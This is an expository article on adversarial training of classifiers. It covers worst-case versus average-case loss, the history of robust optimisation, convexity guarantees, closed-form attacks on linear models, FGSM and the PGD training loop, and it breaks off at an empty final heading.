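# Worst-case and average-case optimisation in adversarial training

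## Expected loss, worst-case loss and what convexity guarantees

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to its input do not make it err. During training, an algorithm looks for changes to each example that raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered examples. The method addresses a weakness that can be present even in networks that are very accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. When they altered the brightness of each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a direction computed to raise the network's error, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

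The usual justification for adversarial training comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics in which one chooses the decision whose worst outcome, over a fixed set of possible disturbances, is least bad. Ordinary training follows the older practice of minimising average loss. Most of the theorems that make robust optimisation attractive depend on convexity, which neural networks lack. So it is unclear how much of the theory applies to them, or whether the worst perturbation is the right one to train on.

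### Three objectives

A classifier assigns a label y (such as the digit 7) to an input x (such as the brightness of every pixel in an image). Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ, and training consists of choosing θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) scores a single prediction, with higher scores for worse predictions. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

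Ideally, one would minimise the risk, which is the mean loss over the probability distribution that produces the data, but nobody knows that distribution. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) describes the standard substitute, empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the average loss over the training examples. Both approaches minimise an expected loss.

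An input perturbation δ is a change added to x, so that the model receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of this change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. All perturbations with norm at most ε form a norm ball of radius ε, which is usually the perturbation set S, the set of changes the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues point out that once ε exceeds 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They use this to discount an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing against a single weak attack.

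With these pieces one can write down three training objectives, where the outer E is the average over the data:

- ordinary training: min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]
- noise training: min over θ of E[ E over random δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
- adversarial training: min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Noise training and adversarial training both average the loss over the data, but noise training also averages over the perturbation δ, whereas adversarial training takes the maximum over δ. Adversarial training therefore optimises for the worst perturbation of each image, but not for an unusually hard set of images.

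Because the objective averages over the data, a low value doesn't guarantee that every image is safe. The robust loss on an image is the value of the inner maximum, as a function of θ. If it is below 0.69, the model gives the correct label more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation can change the model's answer. If the robust loss averages 0.07 over the data, at most about a tenth of the images can have a robust loss of 0.69 or more, and the rest are safe. An average loss of 0.07 after noise training guarantees only that the model misclassifies at most about a tenth of all *pairs* of image and random perturbation, so every image might still have some perturbation in the ball that fools the model.

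Other robust formulations place the maximum differently. Gambella and colleagues describe a version of linear regression in which a disturbance Δ may alter the whole table X of training inputs at once. The learner solves min over β of max over Δ of g(y − β₀ − (X + Δ)β), where β₀ and β are the regression coefficients and g measures the size of the errors. The maximum is taken once, for the whole data set, with no average outside it.

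### When the average and the maximum disagree

Suppose only four perturbations are possible, all equally likely. Model A has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on them, and Model B has a loss of 3 on each. Expected-loss minimisation selects A because its mean loss is 2, compared with 3 for B. Robust optimisation selects B because its largest loss is 3, compared with 8 for A.

Let the fourth perturbation have probability p and let the other three share the remainder. A's mean loss becomes 8p while B's stays at 3, so B has the lower mean once p exceeds 3/8. The choice between the models therefore depends on who or what picks the perturbation, because that determines p. An attacker who knows model A and can choose freely makes p equal to 1. Under random noise, p could easily be one in a million, in which case A's mean loss is 0.000008 and choosing B would be far too cautious.

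The maximum loss over S is also the largest mean loss that any probability distribution on S can produce, since one such distribution puts all its weight on the worst point. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2021) make the corresponding point about constraints in *Robust Optimization*, where requiring a probabilistic guarantee under every distribution on a set leads back to the robust problem. Approaches between expected and worst-case loss include distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against a narrower family of distributions, and CVaR (conditional value at risk), the mean of the worst given fraction of losses.

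A solution can also be bad by both criteria. The textbook by Ben-Tal and colleagues opens with PILOT4, a planning problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from a public library of linear programs. If the uncertain coefficients of one constraint are off by up to 0.1%, the optimal solution can violate that constraint by as much as 450% of its right-hand side. Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew the errors at random, independently and uniformly within the same 0.1%. In 1,000 draws, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and the mean violation was 125%. For every problem in the library, there is a solution that withstands all errors of 0.1% and whose objective value is less than 1% worse than the original optimum.

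Where the criteria conflict, Ben-Tal and colleagues concede that the probabilistic approach seems less conservative, but only if the disturbance is random, its distribution can be identified, a probabilistic guarantee is enough, and the resulting problem is solvable. To illustrate the third condition, they compare someone who plays a weekly lottery for life, and can rely on the law of large numbers over hundreds of draws, with a saver, who has only one pension. Sensor noise in a camera plausibly meets all four conditions, but a deliberate attack fails the first because the attacker does not draw the disturbance from a distribution. This is a good reason to use the maximum loss when the threat is an attacker, but not for every kind of disturbance.

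### Origins

Mądry and colleagues trace min-max objectives to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote the 1945 paper *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. Wald's rule chooses the available decision procedure whose largest risk, over all possible states of the world, is smallest.

Stochastic optimisation, which describes uncertainty by probabilities, goes back at least to George Dantzig, according to the survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*. Dantzig (1955), in *Linear Programming under Uncertainty*, divided a plan into stages: the planner fixes the first-stage quantities now and leaves the later ones open, since they depend on random demands. In the version that became standard, the planner minimises the cost of the first stage plus the expected cost of the second. A few years later Madansky (1960), in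 *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty*, set two shortcuts next to each other. One replaces the random quantities by their expected values, and the other, the "fat" technique, replaces them by pessimistic estimates. (Replacing a random quantity by its mean is not the same as averaging the loss. Noise with mean zero simply vanishes under this replacement, and noise training turns back into ordinary training.)

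Modern robust optimisation began with A. L. Soyster, who in 1973 studied linear programs whose coefficients may lie anywhere in a given set. Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject in the next two decades, before several groups, including their own, revived it around 1997. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute the revival partly to faster computers and interior-point methods, which solve large convex problems efficiently.

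Soyster's model lets every uncertain coefficient take its worst value at the same time, so its solutions can be criticised as too conservative. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim addressed this by allowing at most Γ of the coefficients in a constraint to deviate. If the true deviations are independent and symmetric, a solution that withstands any Γ deviations among n uncertain coefficients violates the constraint with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With n = 100 and Γ = 30, this bound is about 1.1%. A worst-case calculation over a well-chosen set can therefore give a probabilistic guarantee, but this guarantee requires independent deviations, and an attacker who coordinates changes to many pixels breaks that assumption.

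### What makes a robust problem tractable

The worst case appealed partly because it can be easier to compute with than probabilities. Bertsimas and colleagues used 300 past monthly returns on ten assets to look for portfolios that trade expected return against the probability of a loss. Solving the probabilistic problem exactly at 8 levels of return took about 5.2 hours on a laptop. Solving 600 robust versions, which require a non-negative return for every outcome in a chosen set, took just under 10 minutes. The exact solutions lowered the probability of a loss by at most 2 to 3 percentage points. After the researchers randomly changed the return data by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio beat the exact solution at every level of return. This was a single random trial, though they call the result typical. An earlier version of the survey (2007) reports a similar pattern for stock-keeping.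 Robust and probabilistic policies performed about equally when the planner knew the distribution of demand, but when the planner knew only its mean and variance, the robust policy did better by 10 to 13% as demand grew more variable.

Bertsimas and colleagues call a problem tractable if it can be rewritten so that a known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the input. The robust version of a convex problem is in general intractable. For example, the requirement that a·x ≤ b for every coefficient vector a in a set U contains infinitely many inequalities, but it holds exactly when the largest value of a·x over U is at most b. The robust problem is therefore about as hard as that inner maximisation. In adversarial training, the same subproblem is the search for the worst perturbation.

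Ben-Tal and colleagues describe two cases in which the robust version of a problem is tractable. In the first, the original problem is linear and the set is any convex set that computable inequalities can describe. In the second, the original problem is any well-behaved convex problem and the set comes from a short list of scenarios, so one can check them one by one. Between these cases, small changes to the set can determine whether the problem is tractable. One can find the exact maximum of a convex quadratic function over one ellipsoid using the S-lemma, a result from control theory. Over an intersection of several ellipsoids, or over a polyhedron, the same task is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm and most computer scientists believe there is none.

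### Convexity and the four guarantees

A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the segment never passes above it. The graph of a convex function looks like a bowl, and that of a concave function like a dome. A *set* is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, as every norm ball does. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. If there were a lower point elsewhere, the function would decrease immediately along the straight line towards it, so the starting point could not be a local minimum.

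Adversarial training minimises the loss over θ and maximises it over δ, so ideally the loss is convex in θ and concave in δ. The table lists what follows for a single example, with sufficient conditions for each case.

| Guarantee | What it provides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inner exactness | One can compute the worst perturbation | L is concave in δ, and S is convex, closed and bounded; or the problem has special structure |
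| Outer convexity | Every local minimum of the robust loss is global | L is convex in θ for each fixed δ in S, and the set of allowed θ is convex |
| Usable subgradient | Repeated steps along gradients taken at worst perturbations lead to the minimum | Outer convexity, an exact worst perturbation at each step, bounded gradients, and suitably shrinking steps |
| Minimax equality | The value is the same whether the classifier or the attacker moves first | L is continuous, convex in θ and concave in δ; both sets are convex, and at least one is closed and bounded |

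If the loss is concave in δ, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly because any local maximum is also global. Concavity is not necessary, as the S-lemma and the short list of scenarios show. If the loss is convex in δ, its maximum over a box occurs at a corner, but an ℓ∞ ball around a 784-pixel MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶, which is too many to check without further structure.

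Outer convexity requires much less. L must be convex in the parameters for each fixed δ, but there is no condition on how L depends on δ or on the shape of S. At any point on the segment between two parameter settings, the loss for each δ lies on or below the straight line between the losses at the two ends, and each of those losses is at most the robust loss at its end. The line between the two robust losses therefore bounds the loss for every δ, including the largest loss over S, which is the robust loss at that point. Averaging over the data preserves convexity. A robust loss can therefore be convex even when nobody can compute its value.

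A subgradient of a convex function at θ is the slope of a straight line (in many dimensions, a plane) that touches the graph at θ and lies nowhere above it. Write φ for the robust loss, δ* for a worst perturbation at θ, and g for the gradient of L in θ with δ* held fixed. For any other setting θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ L(θ′, δ*) ≥ L(θ, δ*) + g·(θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) + g·(θ′ − θ).

The first inequality holds because φ is a maximum, the second because L is convex in θ, and the equality because δ* is the worst perturbation at θ. So g is a subgradient of the robust loss, and ordinary training on the perturbed input computes it. A step of size η against g reduces the squared distance to the best parameters by at least 2η times the current excess loss, minus η²‖g‖². For small η the first term is larger, so the step moves closer to the best parameters even if it raises the loss. If the step sizes shrink to zero but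 their sum is infinite, the lowest robust loss found so far converges to the minimum. If an imperfect attacker finds perturbations that each come within e of the maximum loss, only the last equality weakens, by e, and the procedure still gets to within e of the minimum. Knowing how close that is requires knowing e.

Minimax equality holds when the order of play does not affect the loss. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the loss when the classifier commits first is at least as large as the loss when the attacker does. With models A and B from above, the two losses are equal. If the classifier moves first, it picks B and loses 3. If the attacker moves first, it picks the fourth perturbation, and the classifier's best reply is again B, with a loss of 3. Replacing B with a model C that has losses 8, 0, 0 and 0 makes the two losses differ. The attacker can then cause a loss of 8 whichever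 model the classifier commits to, but if the attacker commits first, one of the models has a loss of 0. Two isolated models do not form a convex set, so the condition in the table fails. That condition is a simple case of a theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958, which generalises John von Neumann's result for finite games with randomised play.

### Why neural networks fall outside the conditions

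The loss of a network is generally not convex in θ. For example, a network with two weights in sequence has output a·b·x. With input x = 1, target 1 and squared error, its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give zero loss. Halfway between them, at a = b = 0, the loss is 1, so the graph rises above the straight line joining these two minima. Real networks multiply weights across many layers, so their losses are non-convex for the same reason.

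The loss is not concave in δ either, as experiments by Mądry and colleagues show. They started a gradient search from many random points in the ball around the same image and compared where it stopped. They found many distinct local maxima, spread widely apart. Along the segment between two of them, the loss was convex, highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle. A concave function could not be lower in the middle than at both ends. They therefore describe the task as an outer non-convex minimisation with an inner non-concave maximisation, and argue from experiments that gradient methods can still handle it.

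A guarantee can still hold when a sufficient condition for it is not met, since a non-concave maximisation may be exactly solvable in some other way. But none of the four guarantees is then automatic, and each has to be checked separately for every kind of model, perturbation set and search method.

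## Linear classifiers, where the worst case has a closed form

A few lines of algebra give the exact worst perturbation for a linear classifier with two classes, even though the loss is not concave in δ. One can therefore compare worst-case and average-case training without approximation. The same algebra, applied to a linear approximation of a network, leads to the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack.

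### Deriving the worst case

Let the label y be +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, which is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, and predicts the sign of the score. Adding a constant to the score would not affect the derivation, because perturbing the input cannot change the constant. The product y w·x is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. Suppose the loss is ℓ(y w·x) for some decreasing function ℓ, such as the logistic loss ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is the cross-entropy loss for this model.

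The perturbation changes the argument of ℓ to

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ,

and the attacker controls only the last term. Because ℓ is decreasing, the loss is largest where this argument is smallest. So the attacker has to minimise y w·δ, a linear function of δ, over the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The answer depends on the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖* and defined as the largest value of w·δ over all δ with norm at most 1. Over a ball of radius ε the largest value is ε‖w‖*. The ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so the smallest value is −ε‖w‖*, and the label makes no difference. Hence

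max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(y w·(x + δ)) = ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖*).

If the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ ball), each coordinate contributes at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches this maximum by setting δᵢ = −yε sign(wᵢ). The dual norm is then the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 ball, the attacker's best direction is −y w, and the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm.

The inner problem is solvable because the score is linear and the loss is monotone, and both properties are needed. The logistic loss is convex, so ℓ(y w·(x + δ)) is convex in δ, which would normally make it hard to maximise. For an ℓ∞ ball, however, the signs of the weights identify the worst corner, so there is no need to check them all. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that with three or more classes the robust loss of a linear model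 is still convex but has no comparably simple expression. The attacker can then push towards several rival classes, and the best direction for one may be a poor direction for another.

If ℓ is convex, the outer problem is also well behaved, because the loss is convex in w for each fixed δ. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves both the formula and the convexity of the robust loss. Since the worst perturbation is also exact, the first three guarantees hold. Minimax equality does not follow, because the loss is not concave in δ. A learner and an attacker who alternate best responses may also never converge.

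### How far apart the average and the worst case are

If a classifier has 10,000 inputs and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, the absolute weights sum to 100. When an attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.01, the worst perturbation moves the score by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0.

If each coordinate changes by as much as in the worst case, but with its sign chosen by a coin toss, the score shifts by the sum of 10,000 independent terms of ±0.0001. This sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the worst-case shift.

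For a correctly classified example with y w·x = 0.5, the logistic loss is 0.474. The worst perturbation raises it to 0.974 and flips the prediction. A perturbation with random signs raises the loss by only about 0.00001 on average. It would need to produce a shift of 50 standard deviations to flip the prediction, which has probability below e⁻¹²⁵⁰ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms. The loss used in noise training would therefore barely reflect a weakness that an attacker can exploit on every such example.

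The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of inputs, and it is this large because the weights are all of equal size. In general the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which lies between 1 and √d for d inputs. If the score depended on a single input, choosing the sign of the perturbation at random would find the worst case half the time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the growth with dimension to explain why neural networks are vulnerable. As *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts, they concluded that even a simple linear model has adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

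Squared error permits the same comparison, although it is not a decreasing function of the score. Let r = w·x − t be the error of a linear regression with target t. A perturbation can add anything between −ε‖w‖* and +ε‖w‖* to r, so the worst squared error is

(|r| + ε‖w‖*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*².

Random noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, uncorrelated between coordinates, gives an average squared error of

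r² + σ²‖w‖₂².

Noise training is therefore ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the squared errors. The worst case has an extra term, proportional to the size of the error times the norm of the weights, so the penalty on large weights is greater for examples that fit badly. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) shows that the worst-case objective under ℓ2 perturbations is convex, and that for nearly every ε any reasonable algorithm finds its unique minimum.

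### When robustness is the same as regularisation

Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the weights. It was in use long before research on adversarial attacks, mainly to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. The closed form has a similar term, ε‖w‖*, but inside the loss rather than added to it. With the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), the robust loss of an example is max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖*), so an example far enough on the correct side of the boundary contributes nothing, however large the weights.

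A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty outside the hinge loss, equal to c times a norm of w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that this objective equals the worst-case total hinge loss under two conditions. The attacker must divide one budget c among all the training examples, instead of having a separate radius for each, and no linear classifier may separate the training data perfectly.

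The proof relies on the examples sharing a single budget c and on the data not being separable. Perturbing one example raises its hinge loss by at most the amount of budget used on it times ‖w‖*, the dual norm of w. Because the data are not separable, every w misclassifies some example, whose hinge loss is already positive and can therefore rise by this full amount. The attacker maximises the total loss by using the whole budget on any such example, which increases the loss by c‖w‖*. If each of m examples could use the whole budget, the penalty could be as large as mc‖w‖*, which Xu and colleagues consider far too conservative for noise-like disturbances.

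(The textbook support vector machine penalises the *squared* norm. By convexity, the two versions have the same solutions after one adjusts the constant in front of the penalty.)

The equivalence can also combine average-case and worst-case optimisation. Suppose the total size of the disturbance (the budget) is random with mean c̄, but an adversary chooses how to use it. The penalty is linear in the budget, so averaging over the budget replaces c with c̄. Alternatively, one can choose c so that the total disturbance stays below it with 95% probability. The robust objective is then an upper bound on the actual training loss with at least that probability. Xu and colleagues suggest both as ways to set the penalty from knowledge of the disturbance, instead of the usual trial and error on held-out data.

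### Separable data: the same classifier, reached faster

If one linear classifier separates the training data, many others do too, and they differ in robustness. The margin of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, which is also the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify a training example. We write γ for the largest margin any linear classifier achieves.

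Gradient descent on the ordinary logistic loss converges in direction to the classifier with margin γ. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) shows that gradient descent on the robust loss converges to the same direction if every example has the same ℓ2 radius ε and ε < γ. The direction changes only if some examples have larger radii than others, because the boundary then has to stay further from them. In one simulation, Salehi and Hassibi perturbed 40% of 100 training points, and accounting for the perturbations during training lowered the error on new data when they were large.

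Their result concerns perturbations measured in ℓ2, the norm that gradient descent implicitly keeps small. Khoury gives an example where the two norms differ. In his data, the first feature is the label and the others are useless. The maximum-margin classifier in the span of the training data puts a little weight on each useless feature. With many samples, its predictions withstand ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 1/4, while a classifier that uses only the first feature withstands them up to 1.

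In the ℓ2 case, adversarial training does change the speed of training. Charles and colleagues studied logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and ε < γ. Gradient descent reduces the robust loss at a rate of about ln(t)²/t after t steps. This is faster than the general 1/√t guarantee for convex functions with kinks, because the only kink is at w = 0 and the iterates stay away from it. Once the average robust loss over n examples falls to ln(2)/n, no example can have a loss above ln 2, so every example is at least ε from the boundary. Reaching this point takes a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε).

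For ordinary gradient descent, they construct a case with a single example, x = (1, 0) with label +1, and a bad starting point, w = (0, c). The second weight is useless but never changes, because the second input is 0. The first weight has to outgrow it, but is at most ln(t + 1) after t steps, because the slope of the logistic loss approaches zero as this weight grows. With c = 10 and step size 1, reaching a margin of 0.9 takes more than 900 million steps. The same calculation with the robust loss at ε = 0.9 gives 13 steps. Robust training is faster here because the gradient at the worst perturbation contains a term that shrinks w, including its useless part, and the slope of the loss never drops below one half until the margin reaches ε.

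Charles and colleagues overstate the delay in their theorem for this case. For c = 1 and a target margin of 0.5, the theorem implies that ordinary training needs more than seven steps, but two are enough. Their proof supports a bound of exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)) − 1 steps, which still grows exponentially as c increases. Starting from w = 0, however, ordinary training on this example reaches the full margin in one step, so the example shows how slowly training can recover from a bad start rather than how long it usually takes.

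The gradient steps matter as much as the adversarial examples. If the learner instead picks, in each round, an arbitrary classifier that separates all the original and adversarial examples so far, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Charles and colleagues also ran experiments on an artificial two-dimensional data set and on two species from the Iris data, a set of flower measurements. Adversarial training reached a margin of ε quickly and then slowed down. It lowered the *ordinary* training loss faster than ordinary training did, with step sizes tuned separately for each method. Both data sets are small and separable, so these results are weak evidence about larger problems.

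### A radius that is too large

When ε exceeds γ, no classifier can protect every training example, and at some larger radius the best response is to ignore the input altogether. For the logistic loss without a constant term one can find that radius exactly. Let μ be the average of y x over the training data. Starting from w = 0, a small move in direction u changes the average robust loss at the rate

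½(ε‖u‖* − u·μ).

This is non-negative for every u exactly when ε ≥ ‖μ‖. Since the robust loss is convex, w = 0 is then a global minimum, and the classifier gives every input a score of 0. If the two classes are equally common, ‖μ‖ is half the distance between their means, so an attacker with that radius can move both means to the same point.

Liu and colleagues plot the simplest case, a single input x = 1 with loss ln(1 + exp(θx)). At ε = 0.6, the robust loss still falls towards zero as θ becomes more negative. At ε = 1.2, the attacker can change the sign of the input, so the robust loss is lowest at θ = 0, where it is 0.69. They prove that linear models with three or more classes also have a perturbation radius beyond which w = 0 is optimal. A classifier with w = 0 gives the same output for every input, so it is perfectly robust but cannot tell the classes apart.

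Their proof relies on convexity, which guarantees that training finds the minimum of the robust loss, even when ε is so large that this minimum is useless. The proof does not extend to networks, but Liu and colleagues observed something similar when training networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Networks usually start training with parameters close to zero, and during the first 2,000 updates, larger radii produced smaller gradients and slower progress away from the starting point. In some runs, the network ended up as a constant classifier.

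### What adversarial training gains with plenty of data

All these results concern the training data. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study accuracy on new inputs in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, presented at AISTATS in 2025. In their model, the inputs are Gaussian, and a fixed "teacher" vector determines the labels, possibly with noise. They let the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, which allows them to calculate the trained classifier's errors exactly. In simulations, the errors already agree well with the theory at d = 1,000.

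The error under attack has two parts. The first is the ordinary error on unperturbed inputs. The second is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that the attacker can push across the boundary. A training method that reduces one may increase the other.

When all input coordinates have the same statistical properties and the attack treats them alike, adversarial training is no better than ordinary training in the limit of large n/d. For any training radius, the ordinary error and the error under attack each differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant divided by n/d. Both errors here depend only on the angle between the learned weights and the teacher, and with enough data every training radius leads to the same angle.

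The result changes once some features are more vulnerable than others. Tanner and colleagues used training perturbations of different sizes in different directions. If the attack concentrates on directions unrelated to the label, training with a large enough radius makes the classifier insensitive to them. This removes the boundary error, so the error under attack falls to the ordinary error. Protection reduces accuracy when the attack concentrates on directions that determine the label, and there is then a single best training radius, which one has to find by validation. Protecting all directions equally did well in their model, because the vulnerable features have smaller margins and so respond more to the same perturbation.

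They also checked whether ordinary ℓ2 regularisation could replace adversarial training. Even with the best regularisation strength for each training radius, the error depended on the radius. For small radii, adversarial training behaves approximately like ordinary training with two penalties, one on a norm of the weights and one on its square. So the exact equivalence that Xu and colleagues proved for a budget shared across examples does not hold for an attacker with a separate radius for each example.

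### From linear classifiers to networks

A network has no closed form for the worst perturbation, but one can replace its loss near an input by a linear function. Write ∇ₓL for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells how quickly the loss changes with each pixel. To first order,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL·δ.

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the dual-norm argument applies again with ∇ₓL in place of the weights. The worst case over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε adds ε‖∇ₓL‖*. For an ℓ∞ ball, the perturbation that achieves it is

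δ = ε sign(∇ₓL).

This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It requires one extra gradient computation, which can be done efficiently with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in networks. An imperceptible change of this kind changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, assigned to an image. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

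For a linear classifier with two classes, the method returns exactly the worst perturbation, but the first-order formula can still give the wrong increase in loss. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the formula predicts an increase of 0.38, but the loss actually rises by 0.50 because the logistic loss curves upwards from its tangent. An attack uses only the perturbation's direction, so it can work well even when the formula estimates the robust loss poorly.

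Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from a hypothesis about why networks fail. In 2015, two groups connected such attacks to robust optimisation. Ruitong Huang and colleagues, in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, wrote network training as a min-max problem and found the perturbations by linearising around each input. Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban, in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, alternated between the two halves of that problem, at each update perturbing the examples to raise the loss at the current parameters and then changing the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. They argued that adversarial training, which others had introduced as a practical trick, was a form of robust optimisation. Charles and colleagues group this work with that of Mądry and colleagues because both approximate the inner maximum with gradient steps and then train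 on the result.

### What noise adds

Averaging over noise gives a different expansion. Let the coordinates of δ have mean zero and variance σ², with no correlation between them. The first-order term ∇ₓL·δ then averages to zero, and one has to go to the second order:

E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ≈ L(θ, x, y) + (σ²/2) tr(H).

Here H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and tr(H) is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. A steeper slope increases the worst-case term but doesn't affect the average, because noise is equally likely to move the input uphill or the same distance in the opposite direction, and the two effects cancel. Halving the size of the perturbation halves the worst-case term and reduces the noise term to a quarter. The noise term is negative if the loss curves downwards on average.

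Christopher Bishop showed in 1995, in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, that noise training amounts to adding a penalty on the slope of the network's output. For a network with a single output f(x) and squared error (f(x) − t)², the second-order term is

σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f(x) − t) tr(∇²f),

where ∇²f is the Hessian of the output. If f(x) equals the mean of the targets t for that input, as it does at the ideal solution, the second part averages to zero and only σ²‖∇f‖² remains. For a linear model the gradient of f is just w, and this is the ridge penalty again. So for small perturbations both kinds of training favour flatter functions, but the worst case penalises the slope of the *loss* in proportion to ε, and noise penalises the squared slope of the output in proportion to σ².

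### Where the linear approximation fails

The first-order formula is accurate if the gradient hardly changes within the ball. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of ℓ2 distance, the error is at most M/2 times the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. That length can be large even if no pixel changes much. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 8.4.

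Over such distances, the gradient at the starting point can be misleading. Suppose the loss along one coordinate is 2 + 0.1δ − δ², with ε = 1. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so the fast gradient sign method moves to δ = 1, where the linear approximation gives a loss of 2.1. The actual loss there is 1.1, which is lower than the loss of 2 without an attack. The maximum loss is 2.0025, at δ = 0.05.

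*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should usually share a region. The paper reports that they lie in different regions, and that a line in the direction of the fast gradient sign method crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. The linear approximation is therefore less reliable in the attack's direction than in a random one. Crossing many regions need not change the slope very much, and the attack clearly finds errors, but its success rate is weak evidence of how close it comes to the worst perturbation.

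The noise formula has a related weakness in these networks. The output bends only at the borders between regions, where second derivatives do not exist. The Hessian at a point inside a region does not reflect those borders, even if typical noise is large enough to cross many of them. One can still estimate the average loss without an expansion by sampling noise and averaging the resulting losses. But random samples almost never come near the maximum, so attacks such as PGD search for it by recomputing the gradient after every small step instead of relying on the first one.

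## Gradient-based attacks as a substitute for the exact worst case

The worst-case perturbation of a neural network's input has no closed form, so adversarial training uses the worst perturbation that a short gradient search can find. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry and colleagues used.

### The training algorithm

The algorithm processes one small batch of training examples at a time as follows, where K is the number of attack steps and α is their size.

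1. Random start: for each input x, draw every coordinate of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Signed gradient step: with θ fixed, compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Projection: move any coordinate of δ that has left the interval from −ε to ε back to the nearer end, and keep each pixel of x + δ within the range of valid brightness.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
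5. Parameter update: with δ fixed, compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ, average it over the batch, and move θ a small step against it.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign of the input gradient is the same everywhere. Every step of PGD therefore moves towards the same corner of the ball, and the attack reaches the exact worst perturbation if it takes enough steps. For a network, the sign can change between steps, so the attack recomputes it each time.

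On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks of 40 steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of size 2, with ε = 8. Seven such steps can change a pixel value by at most 14, but the allowed interval is usually 16 wide. If the best value is at one end of the interval, one random start in eight is too far away to reach it. The attack used in training can therefore miss the maximum even when every gradient points in the right direction.

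Each parameter update on CIFAR-10 takes eight gradient computations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues did not restart the attack within a batch, because training makes many passes over the data, each with a new starting point for the attack. Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on θ. They justify this by citing Danskin's theorem, whose assumptions their networks do not meet, and by observing that the loss on perturbed examples fell steadily during training.

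### Why the search might succeed

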